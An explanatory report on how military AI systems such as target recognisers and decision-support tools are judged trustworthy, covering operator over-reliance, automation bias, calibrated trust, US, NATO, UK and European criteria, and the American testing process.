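# Assessing the Trustworthiness of Military AI Systems and Measuring Operator Over-Reliance

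## What do trust, trustworthiness and over-reliance mean for a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in imagery, rank threats and propose actions to commanders. Before they field such a system, and often afterwards, they assess whether it is trustworthy, largely by measuring how often it is right and under what conditions. People can still use a good system badly, by accepting its mistakes or rejecting its correct advice. Over-reliance means following a system more than its performance warrants. A test of the system's accuracy may not show how well people judge when to follow it, or vice versa.

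### Three kinds of system

The operator's job matters more to trust and over-reliance than how advanced the software is. Similarly, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, defines categories of weapons mainly by what the operator does in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

A *recogniser* labels objects in imagery. For example, it marks a shape in a drone's video as a truck or a rocket launcher, often with a confidence score. An analyst then decides how to interpret the label.

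A *decision-support system* gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. It might rank targets, or match a weapon to each. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes an American military experiment called Squad X, in which AI combined information from soldiers, ground robots and drones and sent the result to the squad's handheld devices. A recogniser technically supports decisions too, since a label is information. But a label is easier to check, because an analyst can compare it with the picture, while a ranking may rest on a dozen inputs that nobody can take in at a glance.

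The January 2023 version of the directive defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The operator decides when and where to switch it on and, in supervised versions, can stop it. Academic writers instead refer to a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches these terms roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, respectively. There is no agreed international definition, and the American one may change. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

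### One recommendation, from sensor to decision

In an invented example, a drone films a tree line at dusk. Recognition software labels a vehicle under the branches as a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.91. A decision-support system combines the label with a radio signal from the same area, ranks the vehicle fourth on a list of thirty targets, and proposes an artillery battery within range. A targeting officer sees one line on a screen showing the target's type, location and rank, and the proposed battery. The officer can approve the line, check the video, or remove the line. If the officer approves it, the line goes to a commander.

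Reliance on the system is most obvious in the officer's choice, but it starts earlier. An analyst may already have accepted the label without questioning it. By reading the list from the top, the officer also relies on the software to rank items by how much attention they deserve and to leave nothing important off. The commander may then assume that the officer who approved the choice examined the evidence independently, when the officer only accepted what the screen showed.

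Now suppose the vehicle is a logging truck of a kind that was not in the recogniser's training images. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, warns of this kind of failure, in which a mislabelled object informs a high-consequence targeting decision. Nothing on the officer's line would reveal the error, and only the video might.

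The influential review *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) notes that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, the officer might open the video only for targets with low scores, or only for targets near houses. With an autonomous weapon, there is no line to approve, so the officer relies on the system when deciding to activate it. Anyone supervising the weapon also relies on it when deciding to let it run.

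### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

In everyday speech, people do not clearly distinguish trust, trustworthiness and over-reliance, and researchers are not much more precise. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for military testers, reports more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology.

*Trustworthiness* means the properties of a system that justify relying on it for a stated task under stated conditions. A recogniser that is trustworthy for tanks in open desert may be useless for tanks under snow. The National Academies recommend a definition by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre. Under this definition, a trustworthy system, when used correctly, dependably does its job and dependably avoids doing undesirable things. Tate also requires that when the system works with its intended users, it "will dependably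 be employed correctly". This makes the operators' behaviour part of the case for trusting the system, so accuracy figures alone cannot show that it is trustworthy.

*Trust* is a person's belief that a system is dependable when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is how the person acts on the system's output, by following, checking or rejecting it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. Many other factors also affect reliance, and trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each change while the other two stay the same.

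Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each change without the others. Trustworthiness drops if an enemy starts building plywood launchers and the recogniser labels them as real, but for a week the analysts may believe the labels as firmly as before and pass on just as many. Trust drops if an officer hears about a bad strike by another unit with the same software, but the officer may keep approving the software's list because thirty lines arrive every hour and there is no time to open thirty videos. Reliance rises if half the shift falls ill and the remaining analysts stop opening videos that they used to open.

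Razin and Alexander similarly write that too much information on the screen can push operators into relying on a system, whatever they think of it, because they cannot cope with more work. They also cite experiments in which people under stress followed a robot towards simulated danger without trusting it or thinking it competent. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what an operator will do when the system gives a wrong label.

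### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

*Over-reliance* shows most directly when people accept a system's wrong outputs, but a single accepted error does not prove it. If a recogniser is right far more often than a tired analyst who has two seconds per image, following it is sensible, even though some errors will get through. The evidence of over-reliance is much stronger if the analyst had the time and information to catch the error, or follows the recogniser's labels just as readily in conditions where they are often wrong.

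*Under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring a system more than its performance warrants. The distrust behind it is often called *algorithm aversion*. Konaev and colleagues report that people lose trust quickly when a system errs early on, and may then rate it as less reliable than it is. People also tend to prefer human forecasts even though algorithms generally forecast better. In war, under-reliance can mean missing a real target, as when the officer struck the launcher under the trees off the list. Lee and See use the older terms "misuse" for failures caused by relying on a system inappropriately and "disuse" for failures caused by rejecting it.

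*Automation bias* is the human tendency to favour automated output over other evidence. The usual formal definition, from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, is that people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 paper on hiring software). In other words, they accept the system's label instead of looking for themselves. Many writers, including Konaev and colleagues, use "automation bias" for excessive trust in general. It is more useful to keep the term for one cause of over-reliance, because other causes, such as overload or a standing order to follow the system, need different remedies.

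Over-reliance produces two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong output, as when the officer approves a strike on the logging truck. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an analyst who would have spotted a mortar team in the raw video misses it because the recogniser drew no box around it.

Konaev and colleagues describe an experiment that tested 25 pilots in a flight simulator for errors of both commission and omission. To test for commission, an automated alert warned of an engine fire while the other engine readings were normal, and every pilot shut the engine down. To test for omission, the researchers planted faults that the automation did not flag, such as wrongly loaded altitude data, and the pilots missed such faults 55% of the time. Caution may partly explain why every pilot acted on the fire alert, since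 ignoring a real fire is worse than losing a healthy engine. In targeting, acting on a false alarm can be the worse error because the harm is irreversible.

Supervised weapons do not fit neatly into the division between errors of omission and commission. If such a weapon picks a wrong target and the operator watches it fire, the error is closer to commission, because the wrong output was visible and the operator let it stand. The operator can make this error by doing nothing, since the weapon fires unless someone intervenes.

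### Calibrated trust

*Calibrated trust* means trust and reliance that rise and fall with the system's actual performance across conditions. A plot can show this, with one dot for each condition. The horizontal axis is performance, the percentage of the system's outputs that are correct. The vertical axis is reliance, the percentage of outputs that the operator follows. For example, a recogniser might be right 95% of the time in clear daylight, 80% in haze, 65% at dusk and 40% against decoys.

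A diagonal line runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. An operator with calibrated trust produces dots that roughly follow it. Dots above the line indicate over-reliance, and dots below it indicate under-reliance. Researchers often draw the plot with trust on the vertical axis. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) makes the same comparison for automated driving, calling trust beyond the car's capabilities "overtrust" and too little trust "distrust". An operator who follows 95% of the labels whatever the conditions produces a flat row of dots along the top. This operator looks perfectly calibrated in daylight, but against decoys the dot is 55 points above the line.

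Averages hide over-reliance that is concentrated in particular conditions. If nine cases in ten come from clear daylight and the tenth involves decoys, the recogniser is right 89.5% of the time overall, and an operator who follows 95% of its labels seems barely over-reliant. The gap between those two rates comes almost entirely from the decoy cases, where an enemy is trying to cause a mistake.

The diagonal is only a rough guide because it shows whether operators rely on a system the right amount, but not whether they rely on it at the right moments. Suppose a system is right 80 times in 100, and two operators each follow 80 of its outputs. The first follows the 80 correct ones. The second follows 60 correct ones and all 20 wrong ones, and rejects the other 20 correct ones. Both operators fall at the same point on the diagonal, although the second misjudged 40 outputs.

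More trust is not always better. Razin and Alexander warn against designing systems to maximise trust, and note that vendors generally have an interest in doing so.

### Why a more accurate system can get less checking

Checking a system's output takes time, and when errors are rare, it nearly always confirms what the screen already showed, so people stop checking. Up to a point, this is the right response to a good system, but the errors that remain are then more likely to go unnoticed.

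In a hypothetical example, one recogniser produces 1,000 labels a day and gets 100 wrong. Its analysts expect errors and catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. A better recogniser replaces it and gets only 10 wrong, but the analysts have almost stopped checking and catch just one, so nine get through. Fewer errors get through than before, but the analysts now catch one error in ten instead of four in five. A planner who assumed the old rate would expect two errors a day to get through, not nine. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch, because they cluster in unfamiliar conditions where nobody has practice at spotting them.

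The first evidence of reduced checking came from aviation. Konaev and colleagues cite several studies in which skilled pilots and air traffic controllers, used to highly reliable automation, were worse at detecting malfunctions than they were under manual control. Researchers call this *complacency*. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) states that people are least likely to catch an imperfect system's errors when it has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is ending. A targeting cell near the end of a night shift could meet all three conditions.

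The reviews came later, from medicine. Kate Goddard's doctoral thesis (2012) contains a systematic review that Goddard and colleagues also published as an article. It pooled studies that compared wrong automated advice with no advice, and found that wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26% more likely. In four papers, clinicians switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one on the system's advice in 6 to 11% of cases. The review also found that people stayed more vigilant when an aid's reliability varied than when it was constant, which fits the idea that people check less when a system performs steadily well. The review's main weakness, which Goddard acknowledges, is that the studies rarely stated how accurate the aid was. The 26% figure therefore shows that wrong advice does harm, but cannot show that each error does more harm as errors become rarer. Most of the evidence for that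 comes from the monitoring studies.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, tied complacency to heavy multitasking, where manual tasks compete for the operator's attention. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias in people with only a single task as well, typically a diagnosis in which the automation's output was hard to verify. A ranked target list is also very hard to verify, so a light workload may not be enough to keep an operator from over-relying on it.

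The aids can still be useful. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found that correct drug-safety alerts sharply reduced prescribing errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product, were correct for the first ten images, to build credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped here, though in the flight simulator the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice the automation's failures. The mammogram experiment did not compare a more accurate aid with a less accurate one,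 so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the ten correct suggestions at the start. It does show that most readers can follow a wrong suggestion after seeing only ten correct ones. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a more recent randomised trial in which physicians working with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, showed the same bias.

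## What criteria decide whether a defence AI system counts as trustworthy?

No single standard decides whether a defence AI system counts as trustworthy. The US Department of Defense, NATO, the UK Ministry of Defence and the European Defence Agency (the European Union's body for military cooperation) have each published criteria. The lists overlap considerably, and all include reliability and human accountability for what a system does. They differ in how fully they turn terms such as "reliable" into something a tester can measure.

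### American, NATO and British principles

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. They were almost identical to a list from its advisory Defense Innovation Board, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. In short form, they are:

- *Responsible*: people exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they build and use AI.
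- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods.
- *Reliable*: the system has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within them.
- *Governable*: the system does its intended job, and people can detect unintended behaviour and switch it off.

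The Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum and added six tenets for putting them into practice, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office. Most are tasks for offices, such as developing tools and processes. They may lead to measurements of a particular system but are not measurements themselves.

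The five principles still appear to be in force, though with less official support. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a new AI strategy that does not mention or rescind the principles. Under the heading "Responsible AI", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for models without ideological "tuning" or usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He ordered benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days and told officials to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

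Critics see this as a retreat. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a commentary, argues that the strategy treats test and evaluation as an obstacle and makes governance a negotiable exception. The disputed sentence is ambiguous, and Hegseth may have meant obstacles to testing. Either way, officials now have a stronger reason to field systems quickly than to document how each one meets the principles. President Trump moved in the same direction in June 2026 with a memorandum to rescind National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era document on AI in national security, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*.

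Even before these changes, the American guidance was not strictly binding. The director of the GAO review told NPR that the tenets came in a memo rather than a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these responses.

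NATO's members agreed on six principles of responsible use in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They kept these principles when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in July 2024. The main difference from the American list is that lawfulness and explainability appear by name. NATO also set up a review board for data and AI, which began work in 2023 on a certification standard to turn the principles into checks.

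The UK's five principles, set out in a 2022 policy, are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence followed them with Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that tells its own organisations how to comply. The directive relies on documented risk assessments and named senior officers who answer for them, rather than on one pass mark for all systems.

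### The European white paper

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper with annexes on risks, properties and tools, is the most detailed attempt to turn principles into measurements. It is not binding, and offers ministries and industry "food for thought". Ten of its sixteen authors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. These firms know best what engineers can measure, but they also have an interest in criteria that their products can meet.

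The method begins before the critical design review, a late check on the design, when the project team identifies the risks. The team links each risk to one or more properties of the system and chooses metrics for those properties. It then adds mitigations to the design, and testers use the same metrics in trials to see how much risk remains. The stakeholders decide whether they can accept that remaining risk.

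The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) lists 19 risks, one of which, "unreliable confidence information", fits the case of the logging truck that scored 0.91 as a rocket launcher. The annex describes a system that gives high confidence to wrong predictions, perhaps because of poorly distributed training data, motion blur or rain. It links this risk to reliability and reproducibility. The suggested mitigations include testing on data as close as possible to real conditions and making results more meaningful so that people can see what led to a prediction. Most of the other risks concern data, models or attacks on them. The annex classes only two as sociotechnical, dataset sovereignty and degradation of skills.

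The white paper lists 45 properties. Many are familiar, such as accuracy, robustness and explainability. Others are hard to think of as properties of an AI system. "Sovereignty", for example, concerns whether a technology supports the sovereignty of EU members, and "homologation/certification" is a process a system goes through.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) defines every property and gives a metric where its authors found one. The metrics vary widely in quality. The metric for availability is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to recovery, so a system that runs for 95 hours between failures and takes five hours to restore is available 95% of the time. For bias, the annex only advises readers to "use a statistical approach" and cites a paper. For accountability, it refers them to related research. Fourteen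 of the 45 properties have no metric, including usability, predictability and observability, which all matter a great deal to an operator.

A metric can also fail to measure what its definition describes. The annex uses NATO's definition of governability, which requires that people can interact with the system appropriately and that someone can disengage it when it misbehaves. The example metrics include data quality, system downtime, the number of security incidents, stakeholder satisfaction and incident response time. Incident response time is the closest to the definition, but a programme could score well on all of these without checking whether an operator can stop a misbehaving system in time.

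Test results also go out of date, so a certificate of trustworthiness covers only the model and the enemy as they were on the day of the test. The white paper describes an enemy who covers anti-aircraft batteries with vegetation overnight. A model that found the batteries the day before now misses them, and engineers have to retrain it before the next mission. There may be no time to repeat the whole approval process, so the white paper calls for faster ways to requalify a system after each update.

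Alongside the 45 properties, the white paper adopts the seven requirements in the EU's civilian *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental wellbeing
7. accountability

Some civilian criteria for trustworthy AI carry over easily to defence. Human oversight, for example, matters at least as much in a targeting cell as in a bank. Other criteria need to be adapted, and no regulator will do this because the EU's AI Act excludes military uses. The white paper's human-factors chapter covers part of this adaptation, with 18 requirements on matters such as training and interfaces.

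The white paper's ethics chapter contains one of the better critiques of lists like the paper's own. It discusses about 80 papers on ethical AI, whose lists contain much the same attributes. According to the chapter, these lists leave out military concerns such as proportionality and self-protection, give developers no way to make values measurable, and do not help when two values conflict. The chapter favours value-based engineering, in which developers first describe one particular system and its setting, then work out with the people it affects which values are at stake. The white paper never fully reconciles this approach with its own list of 45 properties. Perhaps the list is best read as a set of options from which each programme must choose, giving reasons for its choice.

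### Two properties, from definition to evidence

Reliability is the annex's best-developed technical property. The definition is consistent intended behaviour and results, so that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions are consistently correct in operation. The metric has five parts, which would work as follows for a recogniser trained on summer photographs of vehicles:

- *Similar data*: testers measure its accuracy on new summer photographs.
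- *Slightly different data*: they repeat the measurement in haze or light snow.
- *Very different data*: they show it vehicles of kinds it has never seen, and check whether it flags them as unfamiliar instead of forcing them into a known category.
- *Confidence*: they collect all the labels with a score near 0.9 and check that about nine in ten are correct.
- *Attack*: they alter images deliberately to fool it.

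The evidence is then a set of results for stated conditions. For example, accuracy might be 95% in clear summer weather and 80% in haze, with only 60% of labels correct when their confidence scores are near 0.9. A commander would learn a good deal from these results, including that the confidence scores are misleading, but not whether the recogniser is reliable enough, because the annex gives no threshold for any of the five parts. Another reason for caution is that the annex took the five parts from an article by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology entitled *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*.

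Explainability has more to do with the user. The annex defines it as the ability to explain how a system arrived at an output, and adds that explanations should "generate more trustworthiness" from the user's perspective. This describes trust rather than trustworthiness, since an explanation can change what the user believes without improving the system. The metric is how relevant a piece of information is to answering a set of standard questions, typically "why" and "how" questions.

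Suppose the targeting officer's screen lists the system's reasons for labelling the logging truck a launcher: long chassis, cylindrical load, radio signal nearby. This explanation accurately describes how the system reached its wrong answer, and it could score well. The score depends only on the text, so it would be the same if the officer never read the explanation, or read it and became more confident in the error. An assessor would have to get evidence about the officer from the officer, for example by asking in which conditions the recogniser is likely to fail. That comes closer to what the annex calls predictability, which is one of the fourteen properties without a metric.

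### Scores and readiness levels

Programme managers rarely want 45 separate findings. Several researchers have therefore tried to condense trustworthiness into a score or a level.

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) presents a "trustworthiness metric" to help Pentagon testers plan their work. Pomales and Charnetzki are at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that supports the US government. The metric is mainly a set of checklists about how a team developed its system. One of them has 14 items on requirements, including whether end users helped to write them and whether the team identified possible biases early. The test lead fills it in with the programme's manager and other experts, and the answers produce recommendations for testing. For example, if the team has defined the limits of the hardware, testers should test up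 to those limits; otherwise, they should test until the hardware fails.

This helps testers know where to look. However, a team can follow every good practice and still produce a recogniser that fails against decoys, so a good result on the checklists is not evidence of good performance. The presentation's definition of trustworthiness is also narrow. It comes from a glossary by the US standards institute NIST, and concerns whether a system protects privacy and keeps information confidential, intact and available, so a recogniser could satisfy it and still mislabel every truck. The checklists cover much more, but Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate them in pilots.

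They do not combine the answers into one number. Others might be tempted to, and the usual method is a weighted average. In this invented example, a recogniser needs 80 points to pass:

| Property | Score out of 100 | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 95 | 30% | 28.5 |
| Robustness to decoys | 40 | 20% | 8.0 |
| Data security | 95 | 20% | 19.0 |
| Availability | 98 | 15% | 14.7 |
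| Traceability | 92 | 15% | 13.8 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **84.0** |

The recogniser passes comfortably, although it is wrong about decoys more than half the time. Perfect robustness would have added only 12 points. The result also depends heavily on the weights. If accuracy and robustness swap weights, the total falls to 78.5 and the recogniser fails. A property missing from the table effectively has a weight of zero, and this table has no row for what operators do with a wrong label.

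One remedy is to set a minimum for each property. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose a version of this. They start from Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has proved itself in operation). In their view the scale suits hardware better than AI, because a model can reach level 7 with a prototype in an operational environment and then fail on inputs unlike its training data. They add five criteria:

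- *alignment*: the system's behaviour matches the commander's intent and the rules of engagement
- *justified confidence*: test results support relying on it
- *governance*: someone oversees it throughout its life
- *data readiness*: its training and test data suit the mission
- *human readiness*: its users know how to work with it and where it fails

A system must meet every criterion, so a high score on one cannot make up for failure on another. If the minimum were 70 for every property, the recogniser in the table would fail. This rule can be too strict, since a system might fail over a property that hardly matters to its mission. Browne and Bailey therefore let commanders field a system that only partly meets a criterion when the need is urgent, as long as the shortfall is known. They largely leave the minimum standards to be worked out, and admit that a judgement of human readiness can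 be subjective. The evidence they suggest ranges from the share of operators who have completed training, which is a poor predictor of how they will act, to their performance in exercises, which is a much better one.

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, studied MAST, a checklist that draws on the US intelligence community's standards for good analysis. They compared decision-support systems designed to meet the checklist well with others designed to meet it poorly. People generally rated the better designs higher, and their ratings correlated closely with how much they trusted the system. But higher ratings did not necessarily mean that person and system performed better together, and Salehi and colleagues conclude that the link between MAST and appropriate trust remains an open question. This is a serious problem for using such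 ratings as a safety measure, because a good rating could increase over-reliance if it makes people trust a system more without helping them notice its errors.

### The system alone and the system with its users

The table below sorts the criteria by whether a tester could assess them with nobody at the controls. Some could arguably go in either column.

| Source | Mainly about the system alone | About the system with its users |
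|---|---|---|
| US principles | equitable, reliable | responsible, traceable, governable |
| NATO principles | reliability, bias mitigation | lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, governability |
| UK principles | reliability, bias and harm mitigation | human-centricity, responsibility, understanding |
| European properties (examples) | accuracy, robustness, generalisation, availability | controllability, explainability, predictability, usability |
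| Browne and Bailey | alignment, data readiness | justified confidence, governance, human readiness |

Principles about users make up more than half of the American, NATO and British lists, but user-related criteria get less attention when it comes to measurement. The European annex gives formulas for accuracy and availability, and lists things to measure for robustness. It gives nothing for usability or predictability, and for controllability it only refers to two technical reports.

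The white paper's treatment of human-machine teams shows how users are left out. The European Defence Agency gives three examples of criteria for judging such a team: observability, predictability and directability. They mean roughly that the person and the system can understand, anticipate and direct each other. Observability and predictability are on the list of 45 properties, but without metrics. The list also defines observability differently, as how well someone can infer a system's internal states from its outputs. Directability is not on the list, though controllability covers part of it.

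Properties that are easier to measure tend to get metrics first, which probably explains why others still lack them. A tester can run a recogniser on 10,000 stored images overnight, and anyone can repeat the test and get the same result. To measure whether officers can anticipate the recogniser's failures, the tester needs officers, realistic tasks and many hours, and a different group of officers may give a different result. But David Tate's definition of trustworthiness covers how the intended users employ a system, so it includes the properties that still lack metrics.

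### Are broad principles enough?

The best argument for broad principles is that they fit many systems. According to GAO, the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and those it examined ranged from target recognition to AI agents. No single accuracy threshold could suit them all. Browne and Bailey point out that a 5% error rate has different implications in a system that controls a lethal weapon than in one that only makes recommendations. Principles also last longer than thresholds, and countries with different laws and equipment can agree on them.

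The argument against relying on principles without thresholds is that assessors can hardly ever use them to fail a system. The American principles, for example, require people to exercise "appropriate" judgement and have an "appropriate" understanding of the technology. Two assessors could disagree about whether a recogniser with 80% accuracy in haze is reliable without either of them misreading the principle. Assessors under pressure to field the system are likely to choose the more generous reading.

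These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a threshold does not have to be universal. A ministry can keep its principles and require each programme to set its own thresholds before testing starts, when nobody yet knows which ones the system will meet. For the recogniser, one could be a minimum share of correct labels in haze, and another a minimum share of wrong labels that officers catch before those labels reach a commander. The European annex is detailed, but it has metrics only for the labels and doesn't measure the officers' performance.

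## How are military AI systems tested, and who decides on the results?

The American process for testing military AI is the best publicly documented. Suppose a company is building a model for the US Army that finds rocket launchers in drone video. Testers first examine the model on its own, then the model inside its equipment, then the equipment with its users, and finally an equipped unit on a realistic mission. Someone has to monitor the system after it is fielded. These stages don't strictly run in order, because engineers keep retraining the model, and each new version needs some of the tests again.

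Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. Testers look for faults and check whether the system meets its specifications. The Department of Defense (DoD) guidebook *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) provides guidance for this work. Operational testing checks whether the system works when representative users carry out realistic missions with it. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing.

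### Four sets of data

A recogniser learns from labelled images, and testers need other labelled images to find out how well it has learned. The manual divides the data into four sets:

- *Training data*: developers teach the model with these images, which can be real, synthetic or both. Nobody may use them to evaluate operational performance.
- *Validation data*: these come from the same population as the training data. Developers use them to check how the learning is going and to adjust its settings.
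- *Test data*: these measure the finished model. Developers and testers share them, so that both sides evaluate the model in the same way.
- *Independent test data*: testers withhold these from the developers. The set has no image in common with the other three.

In a hypothetical case, the company films three July flights over one training ground and extracts 50,000 frames. It trains the model on 40,000 of them and splits the rest between validation and test. The recogniser gets 97% of the test frames right, partly because frames filmed a second apart are nearly identical, and partly because it has learned what that training ground looks like. The Army's testers then run it on 2,000 frames the company has never seen, which show farmland in November, with logging trucks, plywood launchers and a smeared lens. It gets 81% of these right, which is a much better guide to the accuracy a targeting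 officer would see.

The independent set must represent real operations. Under the manual, it draws on existing planning scenarios, mixes familiar examples with new ones, and allows for erroneous inputs. The programme manager and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data.

Even a well-guarded test set can become less reliable with repeated use, because the company's engineers learn a little about the images from every score they receive. If they retrain the model ten times and keep the version with the best score, they have partly fitted it to a test they never saw. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time so that it covers more of the conditions the system will face, and the new images would also help with this problem.

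### Testing the model

The first test needs only the trained model and a set of labelled images. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because small changes in the input can change the output and the models are often too complex to inspect. Testers therefore can't easily generalise from one test to the next. For example, a recogniser that finds launchers in sunshine and in rain may still miss them in fog.

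The manual requires each programme's test strategy to include model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. All three come from a *confusion matrix*, a table that compares the model's labels with the truth. Here is an invented one for 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers:

| | Labelled "launcher" | Labelled "not a launcher" |
|---|---|---|
| **Launchers (100)** | 80 | 20 |
| **Other vehicles (900)** | 40 | 860 |

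- *Accuracy* is the share of all labels that are correct: (80 + 860) ÷ 1,000 = 94%.
- *Precision* is the share of "launcher" labels that are correct: 80 ÷ (80 + 40) = 67%.
- *Recall* is the share of real launchers that the model finds: 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%.

Accuracy is the least useful of the three measures here, because a program that labelled every vehicle "not a launcher" would be 90% accurate and never find a launcher. Precision matters more to the driver of the logging truck, since one in three "launcher" labels is wrong, while recall matters more to the soldiers a missed launcher might hit.

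Engineers can usually trade precision against recall by changing how confident the model must be before it labels something a launcher. With a stricter setting, the model might find 60 of the 100 launchers and mislabel only ten other vehicles as launchers. Precision would rise to 86% and recall would fall to 60%, while accuracy would barely change, from 94% to 95%. No formula can settle which setting is better, because that depends on what happens after a label appears and how much harm each kind of error does.

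The figures also depend on the proportion of launchers in the test. Suppose only ten vehicles in 1,000 are launchers, which may be closer to the proportion in ordinary drone footage, and the model performs as before on each type of vehicle. It finds eight launchers and mislabels about 44 other vehicles as launchers. Accuracy rises slightly, to 95%, but precision falls to 15%, so roughly six "launcher" labels in seven are wrong. An officer who had read only the original test report would expect one in three to be wrong. This is a good reason to use representative data, as the manual requires, and to report how common the targets were.

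Testers also measure how well the model performs under deliberate attack, and whether its performance is biased or unstable. The manual warns that training involves chance, so the same images can produce different models. The results therefore apply only to the trained version that was tested. They go into a *model card*, a short document on the model's capabilities, limitations and performance. The manual sets no general pass mark. Developers repeat the training until the model meets the values in the programme's own requirements.

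### From the model to the mission

In the integration test, engineers put the model into the equipment that will run it. The company may have trained the recogniser on a rack of powerful computers, while the drone has one small chip. To make it fit, engineers compress the model, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely, which can lower its recall. The manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression, check how the model interacts with other components, and evaluate the consequences of its errors.

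Many systems contain several models, and their errors compound. If a recognition model finds 80% of launchers and a ranking model puts 90% of those near the top of the list, only 72% of launchers end up where an officer is likely to see them. Testing each model separately would miss this, so the integration test should measure the complete system's performance and list the ways it fails.

The human-systems test adds analysts and officers like those who will use the system, and they work with its real screen and instructions. Testers look at things such as usability, workload, and whether users notice when the system behaves unexpectedly. The guidebook places some of this work, including testing calibrated trust, in development, when a confusing screen is still easy to change. The results should go back to the designers and whoever writes the instructions.

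Next, in the operational test, an independent test organisation gives the system to a typical unit, which tries to carry out its mission. For the recogniser, this could mean a targeting cell working night shifts while a drone films a range with real launchers, decoys and civilian trucks. Testers judge whether the unit can accomplish the mission (*effectiveness*) and whether the system is reliable, supportable and safe enough to use in the field (*suitability*). Where relevant, they also assess survivability and lethality. The manual also includes attacks on the AI itself, including *data poisoning*, in which an enemy corrupts the data the model learns from, and *evasion*, in which the enemy disguises the model's input.

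Live tests are expensive, so they are often small. If the test range has 12 launchers and the recogniser finds nine, its measured recall is 75%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The manual therefore lets testers combine live trials with simulation, especially for rare or dangerous conditions, if they have checked the simulation against reality. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational testing for the Pentagon, rejected one test plan and one master plan because there were not enough resources for such checks, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

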